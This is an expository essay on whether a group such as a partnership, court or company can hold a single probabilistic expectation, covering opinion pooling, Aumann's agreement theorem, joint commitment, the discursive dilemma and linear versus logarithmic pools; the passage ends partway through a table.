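# Can a Composite Agent Hold One Expectation While Its Members Keep Their Own?

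## What it would mean for a composite to expect something

A composite agent is a group of agents, its members, that may itself count as an agent. Committees, firms and markets are the usual candidates. Suppose Mara and Tom own an orchard together and must decide tonight whether to pay for frost protection. Mara gives frost a probability of 0.8 and Tom gives it 0.2. The equipment covers all the trees or none, so they have to act as one, but it is unclear what the partnership itself expects.

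People ask such questions for several reasons. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, mention a policymaker who needs a summary of what the experts think, and a company board that must make a decision and may be held responsible for the result. The members need not be different people. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, describe a person whose different "selves" disagree about the safety of mountaineering and who must decide whether to go on a hike.

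### The basic terms

A probability distribution gives every possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Mara's distribution over tonight's weather is 0.8 for frost and 0.2 for no frost; Tom's is the reverse.

The expected value of a quantity under such a distribution is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, the philosopher Christian List (2014) uses the example of a bet that pays one dollar if a candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives the candidate a 0.6 probability of winning expects 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $0, or 60 cents. A probability is itself the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so the word "expectation" can cover both probabilities and expected values.

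Utility measures how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose both partners measure utility in thousands of dollars, protection costs 4, and a frost would destroy unprotected fruit worth 10. Going without protection then has an expected utility of −8 by Mara's probabilities and −2 by Tom's, while paying for protection has a utility of −4 whether or not there is a frost. Mara should pay and Tom should not, although they want the same thing. The two options break even at a frost probability of 0.4.

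Conditioning is the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. After someone learns B, her new probability for A is her old probability for A and B together, divided by her old probability for B:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) describes two people who know that a stranger is an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman, and who both give each possibility 25 percent. One then learns that the stranger is female, and the other learns that the stranger is old. The first now gives a probability of 100 percent that the stranger is a woman, and the second gives 0.25 / 0.5, or 50 percent. They started from the same distribution and applied the same rule, so their answers differ only because they have different evidence.

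English also uses "expect" for something that has little to do with probability. A teacher may expect *of* her pupils that they hand in their homework while expecting *that* half of them will not. If the homework doesn't appear, the expectation *of* gives her grounds to complain, and the expectation *that* gives her grounds to revise her estimate. People often hold both kinds of expectation at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) presents David Lewis's account of social convention, which requires that everyone conform to some regularity and expect that everyone else will too. That expectation is a prediction, but people who live under a convention usually come to demand conformity as well. A group can easily expect things of people. Once both partners have agreed that Tom will service the heaters, the partnership expects it of him, and this doesn't involve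 probability. Whether the partnership expects that there will be frost is a separate and harder question.

### Three tests for a unified expectation

People differ on how much must be true of the partnership before it has one expectation of its own. Three tests, each more demanding than the one before, help to tell their answers apart.

The computation test requires only that some procedure yield a single number, so it is almost impossible to fail. In Elkin and Pettigrew's opening example, three epidemiologists put the chance that polio will disappear by 2030 at 20, 60 and 70 percent. The average is 50 and the median is 60, and nothing about the epidemiologists makes one figure theirs rather than the other. An outsider could do the same calculations for three people who have never met.

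To pass the coherence test, the composite's probabilities must fit together, both across questions and over time. Suppose the partners defer to Mara on the probability of frost and to Tom, who knows mild weather better, on the probability of a night without it. The partnership then gives 0.8 to frost and 0.8 to no frost, a total of 1.6. Dietrich and List explain that a weighted average whose weights change from event to event may not be a probability distribution. Over time, coherence means conditioning on new evidence. The partnership's probabilities this afternoon already determine what it should think if the evening forecast reports clear skies. If Mara and Tom each condition on the forecast and then combine their new probabilities, the result should match what the partnership would get by conditioning its own old distribution. Whether it does depends on the pooling rule, the function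 that combines the members' distributions into one.

The guidance test asks whether the expectation makes a difference to what the composite does. The partners' average is 0.5, which is above the break-even point of 0.4, so a partnership that acted on it would pay for the heaters. But suppose Tom holds the checkbook and acts on his own 0.2. The average then makes no difference, because the heaters would stay off whether it was 0.3 or 0.9. A composite might act for an evening on contradictory numbers, but List argues that we have reason to call a collective an agent only if its behavior as a whole makes sense as the pursuit of goals in the light of beliefs. He allows for local lapses, since individual people have them too, but not for general incoherence. The guidance test therefore includes the coherence test. Later sections apply all three tests to the mechanisms that theorists have proposed.

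### Compromise, consensus and kinds of collective attitude

Members of a group can relate to a collective probability of 0.5 in two ways. In what Dietrich and List call a compromise, they keep their own opinions and adopt the collective one only when they act for the group or represent it. In a consensus, they adopt the collective opinion as their own. Only a compromise, then, gives the composite an expectation that its members do not share. For example, suppose that covering the roses in Mara's private garden is worth the trouble only when frost is more probable than 0.6. After a compromise she will cover them, because at home she still believes 0.8, but after a consensus she will leave them bare, because she now believes 0.5.

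Dietrich and List also ask what should justify the collective number. Mara and Tom get equal weight if the number is meant to represent the members fairly, but the better forecaster gets more if it is meant to be accurate.

A compromise is not necessarily something the composite *believes*. List distinguishes aggregate, common and corporate attitudes, which people conflate in everyday talk about groups.

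An aggregate attitude is a summary of what the members think. In List's example, the current generation of teenagers likes Facebook if enough of its members do, even if they do nothing together and don't regard themselves as a group. The summary always depends on the rule that produces it, and any coherence it has is luck or a side effect. Aggregate attitudes pass the computation test, but nothing more is guaranteed.

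A common attitude is one that every member holds, believes the others hold, believes the others believe the others hold, and so on. Currencies depend on such attitudes, since a banknote loses its value once people no longer commonly believe that it has any. Because every member must hold the attitude, it cannot unite members who disagree. Neither Mara nor Tom believes that frost has a probability of 0.5, so they have no common belief that it does, though they may well have a common belief that the partnership will *act* on 0.5. List also describes a related case, in which everyone in a crowd privately thinks that the emperor is naked but supposes that everyone else believes he is clothed. Such a crowd can coordinate on an opinion that nobody in it holds, at least until someone speaks up.

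A corporate attitude belongs to the collective as an agent. List's examples of such collectives include the United States Supreme Court, commercial corporations and states. A state may act, through its intelligence services, on beliefs about matters most of its citizens have never considered. Corporate attitudes guide action by definition, and they have to be reasonably coherent, which can make them differ from the members' views. If one of three judges accepts both p and q, another accepts only p, and the third accepts only q, then majorities accept p and accept q, but a majority rejects "p and q". A court that must keep its judgments consistent may still accept the conjunction, even though two of its three judges reject it. Groups that reason for themselves in this way come closest to having a view of their own.

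Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, thinks that even this scheme is too neat. A body can have rules for when it believes something without having desires or the ability to act, so on his account corporate belief does not require agency. Such a body might pass the coherence test but have no conduct to apply the guidance test to. He also points out that an aggregate claim leaves a lot open, including which members it covers. "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was evil" is naturally a claim about most Russians, whereas a sentence about what Russia believed at the Brest-Litovsk peace talks in 1917 concerns a few diplomats. Pettigrew concludes that we should stop ascribing beliefs to groups. For expectations, a milder remedy is to report the members and the rule along with the number.

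### Why members disagree in the first place

So far Mara and Tom have kept disagreeing. According to a well-known argument, they should not be able to if they are rational and talk to each other. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people must give an event the same probability, even if their evidence is quite different, when two conditions hold. They must have a common prior, meaning that both reached their present probabilities by conditioning the same starting distribution on what each has learned. Their present probabilities for the event must also be common knowledge between them.

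Common knowledge is a strong condition. If each student in a class has separately heard that the instructor will be late, the students have what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls mutual knowledge, but each may still think that she alone knows. Once somebody announces it to the class, the students have common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

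Aaronson gives a short proof of the theorem. Given what they have learned, Mara and Tom each have a set of states of the world that they cannot tell apart. We build a set S by starting with the actual state and adding every state that Mara cannot rule out, then every state that Tom could not rule out if he were in any of those, then every state that Mara could not rule out if she were in any of those, and so on until there are no new states to add. Their common knowledge is that the actual state is in S. If Mara's probability for frost is common knowledge, it must be the same in every state in S, so it must equal the prior probability of frost given S. The same holds for Tom. Since they share the same prior and the same S, their probabilities are equal.

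Two agents can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are four states, which we can take to be equally likely, and an event that happens in states 1 and 4. The true state is 1. The first agent learns that the state is 1 or 2 and gives the event probability 1/2. The second learns only that the state is not 4 and gives the event probability 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability. But the second agent cannot exclude state 3, where the first agent would have learned "3 or 4" and would not know whether the second agent's probability was 1/3 or 1. The second agent therefore does not know that the first knows its probability, and the disagreement persists.

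Further conversation would normally repair the chain. Aaronson reports a result by the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis about two people with a common prior who take turns announcing only their current probabilities, each conditioning on what the other has just announced. If there are finitely many possible states, the two will agree after finitely many steps. Aaronson proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their estimates come within ε of each other after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. Lack of time is therefore unlikely to explain why a committee that has met all year still disagrees.

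In real groups, then, the common prior is the condition more likely to fail. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman (2015) points to scientists who have exchanged views for decades and jurors at the end of a long trial. They still disagree, even though they have common knowledge of one another's opinions if anyone does. He quotes the economist Stephen Morris, who considers such public disagreement perhaps the most compelling argument against assuming common priors.

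Some writers would rather give up the other condition, common knowledge. *contra common knowledge*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, defends the view that common knowledge never occurs in the real world, and Lederman also thinks it is rarer than people claim. But his reply to Morris is that Aumann's proof needs more than its two stated conditions. For instance, the two people must also commonly know which prior they share and that each of them revises their beliefs by conditioning. If either requirement is relaxed, people with the same prior can openly disagree. A disagreement that persists after long discussion is therefore evidence of different priors or of doubt about how the other person reasons.

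Aaronson also relays an argument by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson that rational people ought to share a prior, because being born as oneself rather than someone else is just another fact to condition on. That argument is about how people should reason, but a composite's actual members may still have different priors.

Philosophers also disagree about whether members should revise their expectations once they know of the disagreement. Elkin and Pettigrew retell a case in which two equally competent friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45 a share. David Christensen holds that the friends should split the difference in confidence between the two answers. Thomas Kelly has argued that one of them may reasonably keep her original confidence, for instance if she assessed the original evidence correctly. If Mara and Tom followed Christensen's advice in its simplest form,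 both would move to 0.5 and the partnership's problem would disappear. On Kelly's view, Mara may be entitled to keep her 0.8, and the problem would remain.

Members can also resolve a disagreement by repeatedly averaging their opinions. In the process that DeGroot (1974) described, each member assigns weights of trust to everyone in the group, herself included, and in each round replaces her opinion with the weighted average of all the opinions. Suppose Mara gives herself a weight of 0.75 and Tom 0.25, while Tom weights the two of them equally. After one round she is at 0.65 and he is at 0.5. After two they are at about 0.61 and 0.58, and both end up at 0.6, nearer to Mara's starting point because the weights favor her. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare caution that agents who do this are not good Bayesians, because they go on averaging opinions that already contain one another's information,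 as if each round brought fresh evidence. The process produces a single number that both partners will act on, but it does so by changing what they believe. Mara would have covered her own roses at 0.8, but at 0.6 she no longer has reason to.

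## Groups that commit to a judgement or reason their way to one

If Mara and Tom compromise on 0.5, something has to make that number the partnership's own view, not just the midpoint between theirs. Philosophers have two main accounts of how a view comes to belong to a group. According to Margaret Gilbert, the members make it the group's view by jointly committing themselves to it. Christian List and Philip Pettit focus on the procedures groups use to keep their views consistent, which sometimes produce views that the members do not hold. Both accounts deal mainly with plain beliefs, such as the belief that there will be frost, so applying them to probabilities takes some extra work.

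### Believing something as a body

On the simplest theory, a group believes something when all or most of its members do. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held a view of this sort and thought that talk of a group's beliefs was only an indirect way of talking about people. Gilbert has argued against the simple theory since *Modelling collective belief* (1987). Gilbert and Pilchman illustrate the problem with an example in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. Joe tells Karen that it's a lovely day because he wants to be pleasant, and Karen says yes because she wants to be agreeable. They then meet Fred, who grumbles about the weather, and Karen tells him "We think it's a lovely day!" What she says seems correct, whatever she and Joe privately think of the weather.

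On Gilbert's own account, people collectively believe something when they have a joint commitment to believe it as a body. A person can also make a commitment alone. If Jake decides to go to the store, he has a reason to go, other things being equal, but he can cancel his decision whenever he likes. A joint commitment arises when several people openly express their readiness to commit all of them together. None of them can then cancel it without the others, unless they have some special understanding.

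Suppose Mara proposes that the partnership expect frost, and Tom, who is tired of arguing, agrees. In partnership business, they must now act like parts of a single believer who expects frost. When the fuel supplier calls, Tom must not tell him flatly that the night will be mild. He may still say that he personally doubts there will be frost, because then he isn't speaking for the partnership. If he contradicts the agreed view in the partnership's name, he breaks an obligation to Mara, and she has the standing to rebuke him.

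Gilbert treats this standing to rebuke as evidence for her account. Two strangers who both happen to expect frost owe each other nothing, and neither can complain if the other denies that frost is coming. A theory that only counts how many members hold an expectation cannot explain why committee members may complain when one of them denies what the committee expects.

The account doesn't require any member to believe what the group believes. One member may have gone along because they wanted the discussion to end, and another because they deferred to someone powerful. Gilbert and Pilchman expect members to drift toward the agreed view, particularly those who had no opinion before, but this isn't necessary. What members must do to keep the commitment depends on its content. People who collectively believe that the universe began with a big bang need only watch what they say, whereas people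 who collectively believe that smoking is bad have to think about their own smoking too. Members can also commit themselves in advance to whatever their leader declares in a certain context, in which case some of them may not know what their group believes.

The partners could likewise jointly commit to believing, as a body, that frost has a probability of 0.5, while Mara keeps her 0.8 and Tom his 0.2. That would be a composite expectation that neither member shares, and it would pass the guidance test if the partners also used it to decide when to run the heaters. It does less well on coherence. Coherence requires giving no frost a probability of 0.5 as well, and the partners' commitment plausibly covers that. But if the evening forecast reports clear skies, the partnership can condition on the report only if it already had a view on how probable clear skies were with frost and without it,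 and Mara and Tom never agreed on one. They will have to negotiate again, and their second agreement may have no connection to the first except that the same two people made it.

### Belief or acceptance

Several philosophers grant that Gilbert has described something real but deny that it is belief. Gilbert calls them rejectionists in *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002). Their argument draws heavily on L. Jonathan Cohen, who defined belief as a disposition to *feel* that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. A defense lawyer can accept, in this sense, that her client is innocent while believing that he did it. Since organizations have no feelings, Cohen concluded that they accept things but don't believe them.

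Most later rejectionists set feelings aside and rely on other contrasts between belief and acceptance. Belief aims at truth, responds to evidence and is not under direct control of the will, whereas acceptance is voluntary and people adopt it because it is useful. A person's beliefs should fit together across all contexts, but someone can accept a claim in court and drop it at home. Only belief comes in degrees. Tom's agreement over supper looks like acceptance on every count, since he chose it for the sake of peace and doesn't hold to it at home.

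The contrast over degrees matters most here. If the rejectionists are right, the partnership cannot be half confident of frost. It can only accept outright, as a premise, that frost has a probability of 0.5.

Gilbert and Pilchman reply by attacking the claim that collective belief is voluntary. In their first example, six strangers are sitting in a train compartment. One says that it is too stuffy, and the others murmur agreement. On Gilbert's theory the six now collectively believe that it is too stuffy, and this belief is what first makes them a group. Acceptance has to come from the will of whoever does the accepting, but no group existed beforehand to will anything. In their second example, the group already exists. After hours of discussion, one member of a philosophy department says that the meeting has gone on long enough, and her colleagues murmur agreement. The members have used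 their wills, but Gilbert and Pilchman deny that the department has decided to believe anything. They contrast this with a department that deliberately resolves, for the sake of morale, to believe that it is one of the best in the world.

Gilbert and Pilchman also object that philosophers arrived at the list of contrasts by studying individual human beings, and that group belief may differ from individual belief and still be belief. They point to Plato, who examined justice in the city and justice in the person separately before comparing them. Wray, one of the rejectionists, answers in *What Really Divides Gilbert and the Rejectionists?* that rejectionism remains viable despite Gilbert's criticisms.

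The train example shows that a group need not choose its beliefs *as a group*. It does less to answer the underlying worry that members may settle on a view for reasons unconnected with its truth, and Gilbert's own list of motives includes several such reasons. When the partners are deciding about heaters, it hardly matters whether their view is called belief or acceptance, since acceptance in Cohen's sense is a policy of using something as a premise for action. The difference matters a great deal for forecasting, because an outsider learns little about frost from a number the partners adopted to end an argument.

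Mohammad Shokri's account stays closer to what members think. On his view, a group believes something when a sufficient majority of its members believe that it is true given certain considerations belonging to the group, and also believe that the majority believes this. Mara could sincerely think that 0.5 is the right figure given the considerations the partnership goes by, and still hold 0.8 herself. Her belief about the partnership's figure would then be an ordinary belief, which nobody would have to decide to have.

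### Acting together without a group mind

People can also do things together without forming any collective belief. In his 1990 essay "Collective Intentions and Actions", John Searle argued that the intention to act together exists in each person's mind, because any theory must fit a society made up only of individuals. When two cooks make hollandaise sauce, one may stir while the other pours, but each also has an intention of the form "*we* are making the sauce". Searle thought that such we-intentions could not be broken down into intentions of the form "I will do my part" plus beliefs about others. He imagined business school graduates who each pursue their own profit, believing that this will benefit humanity and that their classmates are doing the same. The graduates share a goal and know it, but they have no we-intention unless they have made a pact.

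Michael Bratman's 1992 account of shared cooperative activity does not require a special kind of intention. Each person intends that they do the thing together, responds to what the other intends and does, and is ready to help. Their detailed plans must also mesh. If Alice intends to paint the house red, Bill intends to paint it blue, and neither will give way, they are not cooperating, even if the house ends up painted. Their plans would mesh if Alice wanted cheap paint and Bill wanted paint from a particular store, because they could buy cheap paint there.

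Neither Searle's account nor Bratman's requires a group mind or a group expectation. Mara may intend to light the heaters because she expects frost, and Tom may intend to help because he promised her a quiet evening. Their plans mesh even though they have no joint estimate of how likely frost is.

Pettit thinks that such cases fall short of group agency. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), he describes strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain to reach her. They act together, and on Bratman's account they share an intention. But we can only guess what helpful individuals would have come up with if there had been a life raft, or if they had been hikers and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A corporation or a church, by contrast, has standing procedures for deciding what to do across many situations. Pettit says that such a body has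 a kinematics, meaning a way of revising its attitudes as circumstances change that survives changes in its personnel. Conditioning would be one kinematics for a composite's probabilities, and Mara and Tom's agreement over supper lacked it.

### The discursive dilemma

A group with standing procedures faces its own problem, which List's example of the three judges introduced. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed it in courts, and List and Pettit (2002) generalized it in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Suppose a court must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and he breached it (q).

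| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's judgements are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. Two judges support each premise, but only Judge 3 supports both. The defendant therefore wins if the court votes on liability alone, but loses if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results.

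The questions may come up at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September it has to vote on cuts to other spending. The majority's decision in September may be sensible on its own and still leave the party with inconsistent commitments.

One might hope that a cleverer rule than majority voting would avoid the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule of a very broad kind can. They assume at least two members and an agenda that includes p, q, "p and q" and the denial of "p and q". Each member's judgments are complete (for any proposition on the agenda, she accepts either it or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever on the agenda follows from the rest of what she accepts). The group's judgments should have the same three properties,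 and the rule should satisfy three conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of judgments that members of this rational kind could bring to it.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference *who* holds which judgments. If two members swap all their judgments, the result stays the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

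No rule satisfies all of this. For a group of three, the judges' votes prove it. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters counts, and that the same numbers are sufficient for every proposition. "P and q" has one supporter and its denial has two. The court must accept exactly one of them, so exactly one of those numbers must be sufficient. If two supporters are sufficient, the court accepts p, q and the denial of "p and q", which is a contradiction. If one supporter is sufficient and two are not, an odd but possible rule, the court accepts "p and q" without accepting p. The theorem holds for groups with an odd number of members as well as for even-numbered groups, where a tie can already break majority voting. List and Pettit (2004) compare the result with Arrow's better-known theorem about combining preferences in a second paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*.

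### Ways out

Since groups do have fairly consistent views, they must be giving up one of the requirements. List and Pettit go through the options.

A group can give up universal domain if its members' opinions are sufficiently orderly. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If their number is odd, the person in the middle is in the majority on every question, so the majority's judgments match hers and are consistent if hers are. Discussion may help produce such a lineup, though List and Pettit don't promise that it will. A group can give up anonymity by letting one person decide, either always or only when the votes conflict. List and Pettit see something like this in corporations, where directors have the authority to keep the corporation's judgments consistent and shareholders can revolt if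 the directors misuse it.

In a lineup or under a single decider, the group's view matches that of at least one member, so neither arrangement produces a composite that thinks something none of its members thinks.

A group can reach consistent judgements by giving up systematicity. It treats some propositions as prior, votes only on those and accepts whatever follows from the results. In the court the prior propositions are the premises, so the defendant loses even though a majority of the judges think the defendant isn't liable. This premise-based procedure always gives consistent results if the premises are logically independent and the group has a way to break ties. It also requires the members to agree on which propositions are the premises, and List and Pettit admit that they won't always agree. The party's January and June votes could serve as premises for the September vote, but if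 the party had voted on spending cuts first, that vote would have constrained the others.

A group may also decline to judge some of the questions. List and Pettit consider this workable, unlike tolerating contradictions or ignoring what the group's judgments entail.

### A conclusion that everyone rejects

In the court case, at least Judge 3 agreed with the verdict. List and Pettit also describe a case in which no member agrees with the group's decision. Three workers who own their company must decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

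| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Forgo the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Group, premises first | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Every worker rejects one premise and therefore rejects the sacrifice. But each premise has two supporters, so a group that votes on the premises must accept the sacrifice.

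This disproves the idea that a composite can accept a proposition only if at least one of its members does. The composite's judgment still depends on its members, because their votes on the premises and the procedure they use determine what the group concludes. But that conclusion isn't a function of what the members think about the sacrifice itself. The group may also be wrong, since the majority on one of the premises may well be mistaken.

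The example does not support the inference that a composite can also have a probability far from anything its members believe, because List and Pettit deal only with judgments that are on or off. On their usage, someone who judges that frost has a probability of 0.8 fully accepts a proposition about probability, rather than accepting to degree 0.8 that there will be frost.

If we turn the workers' answers into probabilities, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the average is 2/3 for each premise and 0 for the conjunction of all three. These numbers are consistent, since a single person would have them if she were sure that exactly one of the premises was false but had no idea which. The contradiction arises only if the group then turns every number above one half into a yes and every number below it into a no. The average also agrees with the workers on whether the sacrifice is justified, since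 all of them give that a probability of 0.

Settling the premises first wouldn't help either. If three premises each have a probability of 2/3, the probability that all of them are true can be anything from 0 to 2/3, depending on how they are related. Yes-or-no judgments on the premises settle the conclusion, but probabilities usually don't, so a composite that wants a full set of expectations also has to combine its members' opinions about how the premises are related.

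### Does the group's view explain anything?

List and Pettit treat groups that correct themselves in this way as agents in their own right. They rely on a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that something is an agent if we can best explain and predict what it does by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. A chess computer counts as an agent because we predict its moves much better by asking what a good player would do than by studying its circuits. We take the physical stance, which means looking at the parts, mostly when something breaks. For example, we need to know that someone spilled water on a keyboard to predict that the L key won't work.

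Moen (2019) argues in *Redundant Group Agency* that groups are very often in the position of the wet keyboard, because their members are agents who can misreport what they think. In the court example, Judge 1 might care mainly that the defendant go free. If the judges vote honestly on the premises, the court will find the defendant liable. So Judge 1 votes that there was no valid contract, although she believes there was one. Only Judge 3 now votes that there was, so the court finds that there was no contract, even though two of its three judges believe there was.

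Moen's own example is a party deciding on climate policy. All three members believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming, but two of them don't think it follows that the party should support cutting emissions, and their priority is to stop it from doing so. To be safe, they also vote against the proposition that emissions cause warming. The party thus denies something true that the evidence plainly supports and all its members believe. This would baffle anyone who treated the party as a rational believer without looking at its members. In *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), Moen concedes that honest votes would also have produced a consistent result against the policy here, so the misreporting makes sense only if the members are unsure how the others will vote.

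His argument applies to the pay rise, where every worker opposes the sacrifice and any one of them can prevent it by changing a single vote. If Worker 1 denies that the danger is serious, that premise loses its majority and the workers keep their rise. The case that best displays a group with a mind of its own therefore gives every member who cares mostly about the conclusion a reason to lie. The outcome remains stable if the workers care more about getting each premise right, and Moen agrees that such members would vote honestly under a premise-based procedure.

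List and Pettit recognize that members may vote strategically, so they look for arrangements under which members do best by voting honestly. They show that members do if the group treats each proposition independently and if extra support for a proposition can never turn the group against it. But a group generally can't treat propositions independently when they are interconnected. List and Pettit also suggest getting members to care more about reasons than results, perhaps in a society where people want one another's esteem and give it to those who think in terms of "we". Moen replies that a theory of real groups cannot depend on members behaving that well.

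In the 2023 paper, Moen goes further and argues that individuals control the outcome even when their judgments conflict. Whoever sets the agenda can have the group vote on the premises or only on the conclusion, depending on which gives the result she wants. Voters can also change the result by misreporting their judgments. In his example, the group reaches the same judgments under both procedures, and those judgments depend only on whether its members care about the reasons or about the outcome. He concludes that the group's mind is a fiction, though sometimes a useful one.

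Pettit had already argued in 2014 against three ways of calling group agents fictions. The first treats talk of what a group thinks as a figure of speech for what its members think. The second says that people treat a spokesman's words as the group's voice because this lends the group's actions legitimacy. The third says that theorists model groups as agents because it makes prediction easy, as when a scholar of international relations writes that one country "believes" another will disarm. Pettit traces the second view to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a group could speak with the voice of its majority. Pettit replies that the majority may contradict itself, as it does in the court, so a group that wants to speak consistently has to construct a voice that isn't the majority's. He answers the third view by arguing that if we can reliably interpret a group as an agent, then it is one by Dennett's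 test.

*Five elements of group agency* adds an account of how such a voice gets its authority. Members go along with what it requires, willingly or because they need the wages. When a spokesperson states what the group thinks, her statement makes those attitudes the group's, because the members have undertaken to act accordingly. She isn't reporting attitudes the group already had, as a journalist might.

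I find Moen's account of how groups form their views hard to rebut. Knowing what a small committee's members want and who drew up the agenda helps more in predicting its vote than asking what a rational committee would conclude. His evidence is weaker for the claim that members' preferences explain everything. When he explains a result by saying that the voters must have cared about the reasons, or about the outcome, he often infers those preferences from the result itself. Such an explanation will fit any result unless we can find out independently what the members cared about.

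Pettit's case is stronger for what happens after the vote. The party that denied climate change will presumably write its platform accordingly, instruct its spokesmen and turn down allies who disagree. An outsider who knows only that the party denies climate change, and not that nobody believed it, can predict much of this, even after the three members have retired and been replaced. The view came about through misreporting, but it still guides what the party does.

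This kind of usefulness may not show that the group explains anything its members could not. Sylvan (2012), in *How to Be a Redundant Realist*, argues that List and Pettit's central inference is invalid. Group agents often have to believe what few of their members believe, and a group's belief in one proposition may depend on what its members think about others. But it doesn't follow that facts about the group are hard to reduce to facts about individuals, or that we couldn't predict them from the members. One can therefore think that group agents are both real and redundant. That also seems the safest reading of the pay rise, since the workers' votes on the premises fully determine a judgment that none of them holds.

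Members can misreport probabilities as easily as they can misreport judgments. Suppose that Mara and Tom act on the average of the probabilities they announce. Tom wants to leave the heaters off, so he announces 0 instead of his honest 0.2, which lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.4, where the two options break even. If Mara anticipates this and announces 1, the average returns to 0.5, but neither of them believes the number they announced.

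## Combining members' probabilities into one distribution

Even if Mara and Tom announce their honest probabilities, the partnership still needs a rule for combining them. So far it has used the plain average. Most debate about pooling rules concerns two families, which often produce similar numbers but respond differently to evidence and disagreement.

### Two kinds of average

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average. Each member i has a distribution Pᵢ and a weight wᵢ. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1. The composite's probability for any event A is

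P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A).

The logarithmic pool, which many authors call the geometric pool, is a weighted geometric average. It starts from single outcomes, the most finely described possibilities to which the members give probabilities. For each outcome x,

P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ,

where the constant c makes the results add up to 1. The probability of a broader event is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes.

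Elkin and Pettigrew compute both pools for the three epidemiologists, who assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 to polio disappearing. With equal weights, the linear pool is the average, 0.5. The geometric mean of the three probabilities is about 0.438, and the geometric mean of the probabilities that polio will *not* disappear is about 0.458. These add up to about 0.896 rather than 1, so we divide the first by that total to get a logarithmic pool of about 0.49.

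For Mara at 0.8 and Tom at 0.2, both rules give 0.5. They give different results when only one member is nearly certain. If Mara were at 0.99 and Tom at 0.5, the linear pool would be about 0.75 and the logarithmic pool about 0.91. With two outcomes, the logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the members' odds, so Mara's odds of 99 to 1 move the result a long way from even. Any member can also veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. If Tom gave frost no chance, the logarithmic pool would be zero whatever Mara believed. If every outcome had a zero from some member, the logarithmic pool would be undefined.

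The linear pool has a convenient property when we turn from probabilities to expected values. For any quantity X and two members,

E(X) = Σ x × [w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x)] = w₁E₁(X) + w₂E₂(X).

The composite's expected value is therefore the weighted average of the members' expected values. Going without frost protection has an expected utility of −8 for Mara and −2 for Tom, so it is −5 for the partnership. So if members share a utility function and all expect one option to do better than another, their linear pool favors that option too. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem by Philippe Mongin that, among rules that return a single distribution, only linear pools guarantee this. The guarantee no longer holds when the members also have different utilities.

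An expected value can hide a great deal, however. Suppose that Mara and Tom forecast tonight's low in degrees Celsius, and that each has a bell curve with a variance of 1. Mara's is centered on 0 and Tom's on 10. The equal linear pool has two humps, one over each forecast. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 26, of which 1 comes from the partners' own uncertainty and 25 from the distance between each forecast and the mean. For the logarithmic pool, we multiply the square roots of the two curves:

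exp(−x²/4) × exp(−(x − 10)²/4), which is proportional to exp(−(x − 5)²/2).

The logarithmic pool is a single bell curve with a mean of 5 and a variance of 1. It assigns a probability of about 0.68 to a low between 4 and 6 degrees, while each partner and the linear pool assign about 0.00003.

Both pools give the partnership an average expected low of 5 degrees, but only the logarithmic pool concentrates its probability around that value. The linear pool turns the disagreement into uncertainty about which partner is right. The logarithmic pool favors the middle because moving toward one partner's forecast lowers the other partner's probability by a larger factor than it raises the first's. Its curve does not widen as the disagreement grows, so if one partner has misread the weather map, the logarithmic pool is badly overconfident.

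### Learning before and after pooling

To stay coherent over time, a composite agent must reach the same distribution whether its members condition on new evidence and then pool, or pool first and then condition the pooled distribution on that evidence. Statisticians call a pooling rule with this property externally Bayesian.

Suppose Mara and Tom hear a forecast of clear skies, and both think such a forecast is four times as likely if there will be frost as if there won't. Hearing the forecast multiplies each person's odds on frost by four, so Mara's odds go from 4 to 16, and Tom's from 1/4 to 1.

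| | Mara | Tom | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
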